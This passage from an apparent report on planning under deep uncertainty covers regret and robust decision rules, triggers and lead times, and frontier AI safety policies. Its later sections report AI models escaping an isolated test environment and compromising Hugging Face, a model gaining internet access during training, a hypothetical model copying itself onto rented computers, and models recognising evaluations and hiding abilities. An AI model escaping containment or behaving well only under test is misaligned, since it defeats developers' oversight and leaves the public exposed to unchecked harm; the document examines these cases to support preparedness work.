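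However, adding an option can change the choice among the existing ones, even if the new option is rejected. Suppose the government could also launch a crash programme that loses 60 if progress stalls or is steady, but only 5 if it is rapid. The smallest possible loss under rapid progress is now 5 instead of 40. The largest regret rises to 35 for full preparation and 55 for stages, and it is 60 for the crash programme. The government therefore switches from stages to full preparation, even though it rejects the crash programme. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this feature of the rule in 1954.

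It is also unclear which options to count. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, point out that a planner who decides in several steps could include or leave out opportunities that have already passed. If the deadline for starting the crash programme passed two years ago, a government will prepare fully if it still counts that option and in stages if it doesn't.

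Bonanno adds that people can regret a choice only if they learn that another would have been better. Suppose the government prepares fully, loses 30 points and never finds out whether progress stalled or was steady. It knows that stages would have been better either way, by 20 points or by 5, but it doesn't know whether waiting would have been better. By Bonanno's method, the largest regret of full preparation is 20, which ties with stages. A real government would probably notice whether AI had stalled, but it would find it much harder to learn how much it would have lost under a policy it rejected.

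Savage later turned away from rules of this kind. In the preface to *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics and gave personal probabilities the central role.

### Using several sets of probabilities

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler found a middle way in 1989. A planner keeps a set of probability assignments, as in the imprecise probabilities described earlier, and works out each policy's expected result under every one of them. She then chooses the policy whose worst expected result is best. Suppose three advisers give these chances of stalled, steady and rapid progress:

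| Policy | Ada: 70%, 25%, 5% | Bill: 50%, 40%, 10% | Cora: 20%, 40%, 40% | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare fully now | 30.5 | 31 | 34 | 34 |
| Prepare in stages | 16.25 | 21 | 36 | 36 |
| Wait | 15 | 26 | 56 | 56 |

With only Ada and Bill on the committee, preparing in stages has the smallest worst expected loss, 21. Adding Cora changes the choice to full preparation. If the set contained every possible probability assignment, one of them would make rapid progress certain, and the rule would choose the same option as Wald's.

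Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from conditions on a person's preferences. The distinctive condition is "uncertainty aversion". Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. If she tosses a coin to pick the colour, her chance of winning is exactly 50%, whatever the urn contains. An uncertainty-averse person likes the coin toss at least as much as either plain bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet this condition and a few more conventional ones acts as if she followed their rule with one particular set of probabilities. Because the theorem derives that set from her preferences, it does not help a government that has not yet formed any preferences decide whether Cora belongs on the committee.

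Cora alone settles the choice between full preparation and stages, and Mogensen and Thorstad object to rules that give the most extreme members so much power. The rule would rank two policies equally if the extreme members expected them to do equally well, even if everyone in between expected them to do very differently.

Planners could instead act only on what every member agrees about. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines the two approaches. It defines a choice as "objectively rational" if every assignment in the set supports it, and "subjectively rational" if it has the better worst case. Ada and Bill both prefer stages to full preparation, so together they can rule out full preparation, but they disagree about waiting. Once Cora joins them, each policy is the best choice for one adviser, so they can't unanimously rule out any of them.

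### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND start from the plans instead of the probabilities. They call their method Robust Decision Making. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backwards:

1. The people involved in a decision agree on their goals, the policies worth considering and the main uncertainties.
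2. Analysts run each policy through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with a different combination of assumptions each time.
3. They use statistical software to find the conditions that best separate the futures in which a policy fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. The planners revise the policy to deal with those conditions, weigh the cost of the changes and test it again.

The model only has to show what would follow from each set of assumptions, so nobody needs to believe that any one run predicts the future. People who disagree about the climate can agree that a water plan fails if rainfall drops by a tenth, and then discuss what coping with that would cost.

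The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water wholesale in Southern California, used the method to check a plan it had written in 2005. The plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and it ignored climate change. RAND tested it in 200 futures. The agency counted the plan as failing in a future if the cost of the plan plus the cost of any shortages was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 futures.

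The analysts had varied six uncertain factors, and they found that high costs came from three of them in combination:

- rain and snow fell by 10% or more
- the share of that water soaking into the ground fell by 3% or more
- climate change reduced imported water by more than expected

Any one of these on its own did little harm. The agency then considered keeping the same early investments but comparing supply with demand every five years, and acting if the gap grew too large. That change alone cut the failures to about 30. Adding more recycling and storing more surplus water from wet years cut them to 25, and the agency chose this version. Doing everything on its list at once would have removed almost all the failures, but it would have been the hardest plan to carry out.

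The old plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures, but that share depends on which futures the analysts included, so it is not a 60% probability of failure. The new plan copes with many more of the same futures, though the results do not show that the region has since had cheaper water. Lempert and colleagues also report that the analysis won over some local people who doubted climate change, which a climate forecast would have been unlikely to do.

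### Applying the method to AI

Engineers understand fairly well how rain becomes tap water, so RAND could build a model of the agency's supplies. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI companies, governments and AI systems will affect one another. Work on AI has therefore used the method's principles more than its computation.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) draws on climate policy, financial regulation and public health. It recommends giving regulators the means to act early and scale up, making rules that respond quickly to changing conditions, and setting risk thresholds that suit systems whose parts interact in complicated ways. These aims are sensible, but a regulator with a fixed budget still has to decide which measures to fund.

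In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that it is easier to work out what a government must be able to do than to rank AI risks by likelihood. The UK's national risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or less likely than once in 100,000 years. They considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They then listed 65 things a government might need to do, such as stopping the deployment of a model. For each scenario, they asked whether each action would help, whether the government could improvise it in time and whether anything else could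 replace it.

Expert time ran short, so the team did the ratings itself and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice. Twelve of the 13 needed preparation before the crisis. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules the team tried. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to change the outcome of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that condition in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployment.

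If most rules give the same order, a government could start preparing before it has settled how cautious to be. The pilot is too small to establish that they do, and the exception matters because a well-coordinated government that cannot stop a deployment may still fail to prevent a crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that acquired only the top half of the list might gain very little against them.

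Mengesha and colleagues gave every scenario the same weight to avoid estimating probabilities. They acknowledge that the choice of scenarios still weights the results implicitly. FEMA, the American emergency agency, once derived a list of national capabilities from 15 planning scenarios. Twelve of them involved terrorism, so the list emphasised terrorism. The scenarios Mengesha and colleagues chose fit a British government picture of an AI "take-off" better than its "slow burn" picture.

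### A rule of its own or a shortcut?

The developers of Robust Decision Making advise planners facing deep uncertainty to choose a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, over the policy that would be best if their best guess about the future were right. Mogensen and Thorstad examined this advice, which they call "robust satisficing", as a rule of rational choice.

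The case for it begins with the risk of relying on best guesses. The philosopher John Broome has argued that governments facing climate change should settle on their best estimates of the probabilities and maximise expected value. A government that did this with Ada's figures would wait. That would save about one point by her figures, but if Cora's figures were just as reasonable, the government would be accepting an expected loss of 56 by hers. The obvious alternatives are no better. A rule permitting any policy that is best for at least one adviser allows all three, and a rule permitting only a policy that is best for every adviser allows none. Intuitively, it should matter how much of the committee supports a policy.

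That is hard to measure when the committee contains infinitely many probability assignments. In the 1960s Martin Starr, an operations researcher, proposed giving every possible assignment equal weight and choosing the policy that is best under the largest share of them. In the table, preparing in stages is best under 52% of all assignments, full preparation under 40% and waiting under 8%.

But equal weights on probability assignments look like probabilities of probabilities, and Savage pointed out that these average out to a single assignment. Here that assignment gives each future a probability of one-third. A planner who accepts it could have used it from the start to calculate the expected losses, which are 33.3, 31.7 and 46.7. She would then be maximising expected value after all and would have no reason to call the probabilities unknown.

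Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that weights on probability assignments need not themselves be probabilities. If one assignment is correct and the planner does not know which, the weights are probabilities. But if the evidence supports only the set as a whole, no member of it is correct, and the weights measure only how widely a policy is supported across the set. They are not sure this will persuade everyone, partly because Lempert and his colleagues often describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests that one assignment is correct.

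This defence does not work when planners count futures, as they usually do in RAND's studies, because exactly one future will happen. The operations researchers Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta noted in 1972 that counting the acceptable futures gives the same ranking as maximising expected value when every future is equally likely and a result is worth 1 if acceptable and 0 if not. For example, if the government can accept any loss up to 50, full preparation is acceptable in all three futures and each of the other policies in two.

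Robust satisficing is a shortcut to expected value when planners count the futures in which a plan does well enough. It can be a separate rule only when they instead count probability assignments and deny that any of them is correct. The shortcut is dangerous if nobody notices that it weights every listed future equally, since listing five versions of rapid progress and one of a stall gives rapid progress five times the weight. The most useful part of Robust Decision Making is the search for conditions in which a plan fails. That search requires no counting, and the philosophical objections don't apply to it.

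### Good enough or best?

Starr counted the probability assignments on which a policy is best, while robust satisficing counts those on which it is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this choice to one between voting systems. Under Starr's rule, each assignment counts as a vote for one policy. Suppose officials split the staged policy into two nearly identical versions, one run by a ministry and the other by a new agency, and each is slightly better on half of the assignments where the staged policy was best. Each version is now best on 26% of assignments, so full preparation wins with 40%, although nothing important has changed. If an assignment can instead count towards every policy that meets some standard, both staged versions keep their support.

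This works only if the standard is fixed. RAND's studies usually define "good enough" as having small regret, so adding an option can make an acceptable policy unacceptable, as the crash programme did. Lempert and his co-authors prefer regret because decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that avoiding catastrophe matters more. If scientists found that a runaway greenhouse effect was already unavoidable, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be catastrophic.

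Someone still has to set the fixed standard, and that choice can change which policy the most advisers approve. If the government will accept an expected loss of up to 35, all three advisers approve full preparation, and two approve each of the other policies. If the limit is 25, two approve stages, one approves waiting and nobody approves full preparation.

Mogensen and Thorstad also consider whether robust satisficing might be only a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb needs a record of success, and these methods are too new to have one for decisions whose effects take decades to appear. For now, the case for robust satisficing has to rest on principle, and they leave open whether another voting system would give a better rule.

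### Why the details may not matter

The most important lesson for planning around smarter systems holds however these disputes are settled. If a policy is acceptable in every future of a certain kind, it is at least as likely to prove acceptable as that kind of future is to occur. A planner considering such a policy needs a structural forecast of the kind of future, but more detail about which future will occur won't help her decide.

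The original table shows how little agreement a decision can require. Compared with preparing in stages, waiting loses 40 more if progress is rapid and 15 more if it is steady, and saves 10 if progress stalls. Let c be the chance of rapid progress, and make the most favourable assumption for waiting, which is that progress otherwise stalls. Preparing in stages is still better if

40c > 10(1 − c)

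which is true whenever c is above 20%. An adviser who says 25% and another who says 90% can therefore agree not to wait. They do not have to settle which company will lead, what method it will use or how the remaining probability divides between stalled and steady progress.

RAND found the same thing in a real dispute in 2007, when Congress was deciding whether to renew a law under which the federal government shared insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. Analysts varied 17 uncertain factors over thousands of runs to see whether renewal would save taxpayers money. Only two factors mattered much, so nobody had to forecast where terrorists would strike. One was the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses, about twice those of 9/11, and the other was how much of the uninsured losses a future Congress would choose to pay for. The Treasury and the Congressional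 Budget Office had concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay for none of these losses. At almost any other level of compensation, the law saved money. Congress renewed it.

A government can prepare for a smarter system in the same way. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and whether it could legally order the computers shut down. The answers are useful however the model escaped, even if it used a method the officials had never thought of, as Vinge's principle implies it might.

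### When the details do matter

Sometimes the best policy depends on a detail that a structural forecast omits. Suppose a government could move all advanced AI work into one guarded laboratory. This might be a good defence if the main danger is theft by criminals, but a terrible one if the main danger is that whoever controls the laboratory seizes power. Being confident that "AI will be dangerous" would not help the government decide. Pandemic planning has already failed in this way. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and a serious pandemic did come. But much of the plan was wrong because it had not allowed for a disease that people spread without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19.

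There may also be no robust policy. If the government in the table cannot survive a loss above 35, every policy is unacceptable under rapid progress. Testing the policies against more futures will not help. The government has to invent a better policy, make rapid progress less likely, or gamble, which again requires probabilities. This may well be the situation with AI far more capable than people, if the critics are wrong and MIRI is right that nobody yet knows how to control it.

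The hardest failure to detect is a blind spot that all the listed futures share. Mogensen and Thorstad's main example is a RAND study from 2000 by David Robalino and Lempert, which asked whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon. They tested the policies in 1,611 futures and found that combining the two could beat a tax alone, for instance if people learn about new technologies by adopting them. Projected emissions differed by up to a factor of ten across the futures, but in none of them could a technology spread faster than the fastest on record. That limit was reasonable for a study of energy but would be risky for one of AI. Thousands more runs of the same model would never have revealed the blind spot.

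A smarter opponent makes shared blind spots more harmful, because it can look for futures missing from the list, much as KataGo's adversary found positions that KataGo misjudged.

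## Plans that change as evidence arrives

Planners can't test a policy against futures that nobody has listed, but they can choose policies that are easy to change when one of those futures occurs. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value this flexibility.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied steps that a government cannot undo, such as building on a wilderness. Suppose such a step will either gain 10 or lose 12, with equal chances. Taking it now is worth

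½ × 10 − ½ × 12 = −1

so the government should leave the land alone. But suppose it can pay 1 for a study that will reveal the outcome. It can then build only if the news is good, and this plan is worth

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 − 1 = 4

Studying first can be better even when the step looks good on average. If the possible loss were 6 instead of 12, building now would be worth 2, but studying first would still be worth 4. Henry showed that a government will take irreversible steps too soon if it treats the average outcome as certain.

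The same reasoning applies to the invented government that had to decide how much to prepare for AI. Its advisers, Ada, Bill and Cora, each favoured a different policy. If the government could learn the pace of AI progress before choosing, it would wait when progress stalled, for a loss of 0, prepare in stages when progress was steady, for a loss of 25, and prepare fully when progress was rapid, for a loss of 40.

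| | Ada | Bill | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from the best policy chosen now | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| Expected loss if the government learns the pace first | 8.25 | 14 | 26 |
| Value of learning first | 6.75 | 7 | 8 |

The advisers nearly agree on how much the information is worth, even though they disagree about what to do. Similarly, people may be able to agree on how much to spend on monitoring AI even if they can't agree on how much to prepare for it.

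The information has to arrive while the government can still use it. If the government learns that progress is rapid too late to prepare fully, its best remaining policy has a loss of 60. Cora's expected loss is then 34, the same as if the government had prepared fully at the start, so by her figures the information is worth nothing.

Acting and waiting can both be irreversible. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot get the copies back, so waiting keeps its options open. But a government that delays training inspectors cannot have experienced ones next year. Climate policy has the same difficulty, since it is hard to recover either the money spent on cutting emissions or the carbon dioxide released during a delay.

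### Triggers and lead times

Planners who wait need to know what they are waiting for. A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that starts an agreed response. Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues built triggers into a planning method that they published in 2013 and illustrated with Dutch water management. In outline, planners:

1. work out the conditions under which the present policy would stop meeting its goals
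2. list the policies that could replace it, and which of them each early choice would rule out
3. choose signs to monitor, and set triggers early enough to leave time for a switch
4. act now to keep the later options available

London's flood defences follow a similar approach. Under the Environment Agency's plan for the Thames estuary, planners monitor sea level and other indicators, keep land available, and choose a long-term option by about 2040 so that it can be working by about 2070. The plan does not commit the government to a new barrier.

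The sea rises slowly, but AI abilities can double within months. If a safeguard takes L months to put in place and the ability doubles every D months, the trigger has to be at or below this share of the feared level:

2^(−L/D)

If a safeguard takes 12 months to put in place and an ability doubles every four months, the ability will double three times before the safeguard is ready. The trigger for starting work on the safeguard must therefore be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every seven months, the trigger can be set at about 30% of that level.

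| Time needed to respond | Ability doubles every 4 months | Ability doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 67% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 30% |
| 17 months | 5% | 19% |

The last row is more realistic for a 12-month safeguard if officials test systems every three months and then take two months to decide.

Planners who are unsure of the doubling time must choose whether to risk having a safeguard ready too early or too late. If they set the trigger at one-eighth and the ability doubles every seven months, a 12-month safeguard will be ready nine months before anyone needs it. If they set it at 30% and the ability doubles every four months, the safeguard will be about five months late. When the feared harm is severe, it is usually better to risk being early.

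Planners can also shorten their response time. In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued that defence planners would keep failing to predict the wars they fight, and should plan their purchases on that assumption. He recommended faster development, equipment that can be adapted to new uses, and building more things to last a shorter time. In the table, cutting the response time from 12 months to four lets planners wait until the ability has reached half the feared level. By then they know more about the danger and are less likely to act on a false alarm.

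### Triggers for AI

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments assuming slow progress should revise that assumption if AI systems either complete several-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

The software trigger may be close. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach two work weeks by about March 2027. A planner who fears a system that can complete eight-week projects would then have about seven months left, which is not enough for a safeguard that takes 12 months. A planner who fears a system that can do a year's work would have about 17 months. Real projects are messier than METR's tasks, so the trigger may come later.

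The research trigger is harder to observe, because only the companies know how much of their research AI is doing. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to develop standard measures and share them, but expect each company to hesitate for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators.

They also warn against automatic "trip wires" and would rather use milestones to prompt a reassessment. AI systems have already passed several, such as professional examinations, and no single one changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose, as they warn, but nobody had agreed in advance how to respond to those milestones. The record therefore supports agreeing on responses early at least as much as it supports avoiding trip wires.

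Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues propose triggering security measures when systems demonstrate certain abilities, even if no product uses those abilities yet, and triggering help for workers when job losses are observed. But expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislation and administration, so governments have to create those programmes before the losses occur.

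Triggers are especially hard to use when several parties have to act together. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players must jointly contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapses when they don't know exactly how much is enough. Suppose ten players can each contribute 10, and each will lose 50 unless the total reaches 100. If everyone else contributes, a player who refuses saves 10 but loses 50. Now suppose the required total is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150. Refusing still saves 10 but raises the chance of catastrophe by only ten percentage points, an expected loss of 5, so every player has a reason to refuse.

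Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their "if-then" plans. Each plan would specify the threshold, the response and the resources behind it, and a company that failed to act could lose a bond. The registry would show each party what the others intend to do, though it would not identify the point at which danger begins.

The pilot study of capability-based planning rated what a government must be able to do in response to an AI crisis, but Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that it does not specify when to invest. Some of its recommendations are cheap enough to adopt without waiting for a trigger. A government could name a lead institution for each type of crisis, check its contacts with AI companies and allied regulators, and agree on signs that would prompt a review of the scenarios. The United States kept using a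 set of crisis scenarios from the mid-2000s long after the threats had changed.

New laws make this preparation more urgent, because an incident report helps only if the agency that receives it can act on it. The European Union and California now require AI companies to report serious incidents, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

### What AI developers have done

By 2025, twelve companies had published policies for severe AI risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In these policies, a company usually states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A system has High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented ones. The framework requires OpenAI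 to have adequate safeguards before it releases a High system, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the isolated environment where the company was testing them and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that OpenAI might already have crossed its Critical threshold for hacking. The company had promised to "halt further development" if its models reached that threshold, until it had specified adequate safeguards.

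OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded after concluding on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next and put its largest planned training run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter controls, while much of the rest stayed paused until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

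OpenAI also set a good small trigger for pausing work. When its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

The Critical threshold did lead to action, but OpenAI had to build many of the safeguards after its model may have reached that threshold. A trigger that leaves too little lead time makes a pause necessary, though pausing is much better than continuing without the safeguards.

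A longer interruption followed after a model in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discussed how AI developers could adopt them. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

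OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access.

When nobody knows whether a system is dangerous, development continues under a trigger until a test finds a listed danger, but stops under a safety case until someone can show that the system is safe. Safety cases therefore give some protection against dangers that nobody listed. Their weak point is whoever judges them. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations under the company's framework, and leadership can reject them, though a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

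The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August Anthropic argued it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. On 30 November it postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if, by its own judgment, it has not made enough progress on safety by January.

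Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. If abilities double every 3.6 months, 90 days is about four-fifths of a doubling and 14 days is about an eighth. Fourteen days may be enough to spot an obvious fault, but it leaves little time to fix it.

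Competition makes all these commitments harder to keep. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues report that under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, any slowdown depends on rivals taking measures that others can verify. If every company has such a clause, each may wait for the others to act first.

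OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, starting with the ability to monitor a model reliably (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

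A developer can measure perplexity early, but it would make a poor trigger on its own. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, and its proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

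### Tests that a model can recognise

A trigger also depends on the test used to detect it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in ways its pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI discovered this during limited internal use, paused access and built new tests from the failures. This is a good example of adaptive planning, but it worked because the problem appeared while few people were using the model.

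The harder case is a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. In a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, language models tried to tell test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then.

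The wilderness example can show how much this matters. Suppose the irreversible step is releasing a model, which will gain 10 if the model is safe and lose 12 if it is not. A safe model always passes the test, and an unsafe one passes with probability m. Paying 1 for the test and releasing the model if it passes is then worth

½ × 10 − ½ × m × 12 − 1 = 4 − 6m

With a perfect test, the plan is worth the original 4. If two-thirds of unsafe models pass, it is worth nothing, and if more pass, the developer would do better never to release the model.

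Hidden ability also shortens lead time. If a model shows only half of what it can do, the trigger comes one doubling late, which is four months at the faster rate in the table. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block further progress if they do so too often, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This helps only if developers can detect the recognition. They therefore also need to monitor what models do in ordinary use, and should not treat a test that finds no sign of an ability as proof that the model lacks it.

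### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to act on this imperfect evidence or wait for better. The International AI Safety Report (second edition, February 2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may impose needless burdens or entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprotected when AI progresses quickly.

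Early action has drawbacks that are easy to overlook, partly because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues note that rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open research and delay tools that would help defenders. They also warn that people can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

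Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Examples include better computer security, stronger public institutions and more competition. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone relying on a few organisations not to fail. They also think drastic measures designed for superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

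Much of the resilience agenda is worth carrying out whatever one's view of AI, since it would help in many of the futures that planners fear. It does not help with harm from which nobody can recover. Secure hospitals and spare power stations help a country get through a cyberattack, but they would not help against an AI system that had permanently taken control. Narayanan and Kapoor think such an outcome is unlikely, but a planner who gives it even a few per cent chance has reason to want some measures to prevent it.

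The case for temporary restrictions is that a government can lift them later, while a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. But restrictions can also become permanent. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn that early policy choices shape what is possible later, and recommend letting policymakers change what a threshold measures as well as its value. They would also count modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence rather than wait for observed harm. Disclosure rules, independent testing and whistleblower protection are good early measures because they cost relatively little and produce evidence for later decisions.

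### Leaving decisions to later advisers

If AI advisers keep improving, planners could leave the hardest questions to them. OpenAI, for example, already expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Postponing a decision makes sense if the choice will still be open when better advisers are available.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that some decisions cannot be postponed. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, which could lead to new weapons, small groups seizing power, and disputes over the rights of AI systems or the ownership of resources in space. They agree that AI could help with many of these problems, but some may arise before AI is trustworthy enough to advise on them.

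Other problems need institutions that work at human speed. If a danger is four years away and the treaty to prevent it will take three years to negotiate, excellent advice that arrives in two years will be a year too late. Some agreements are also easier to reach early. While countries don't know which of them will lead in AI, they all have a reason to accept rules that protect those that fall behind. Once a country is in the lead, it may no longer have that reason.

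Leaving a question to a later adviser also assumes that the right people will still be able to ask it. A group that has used AI to seize power may have the best advice available and not want to share it. So a government can reasonably postpone deciding how to divide up resources in distant space, but not deciding who will have the authority to make that choice.

Officials need to prepare well before they can trust an AI adviser. If they want to rely on a system's five-year forecasts in 2032, they need to start collecting such forecasts by 2027 so that they can score them in time, and that record will not automatically apply to later systems. They also need people who can check the system's answers and the legal power to overrule it, both of which take years to establish.
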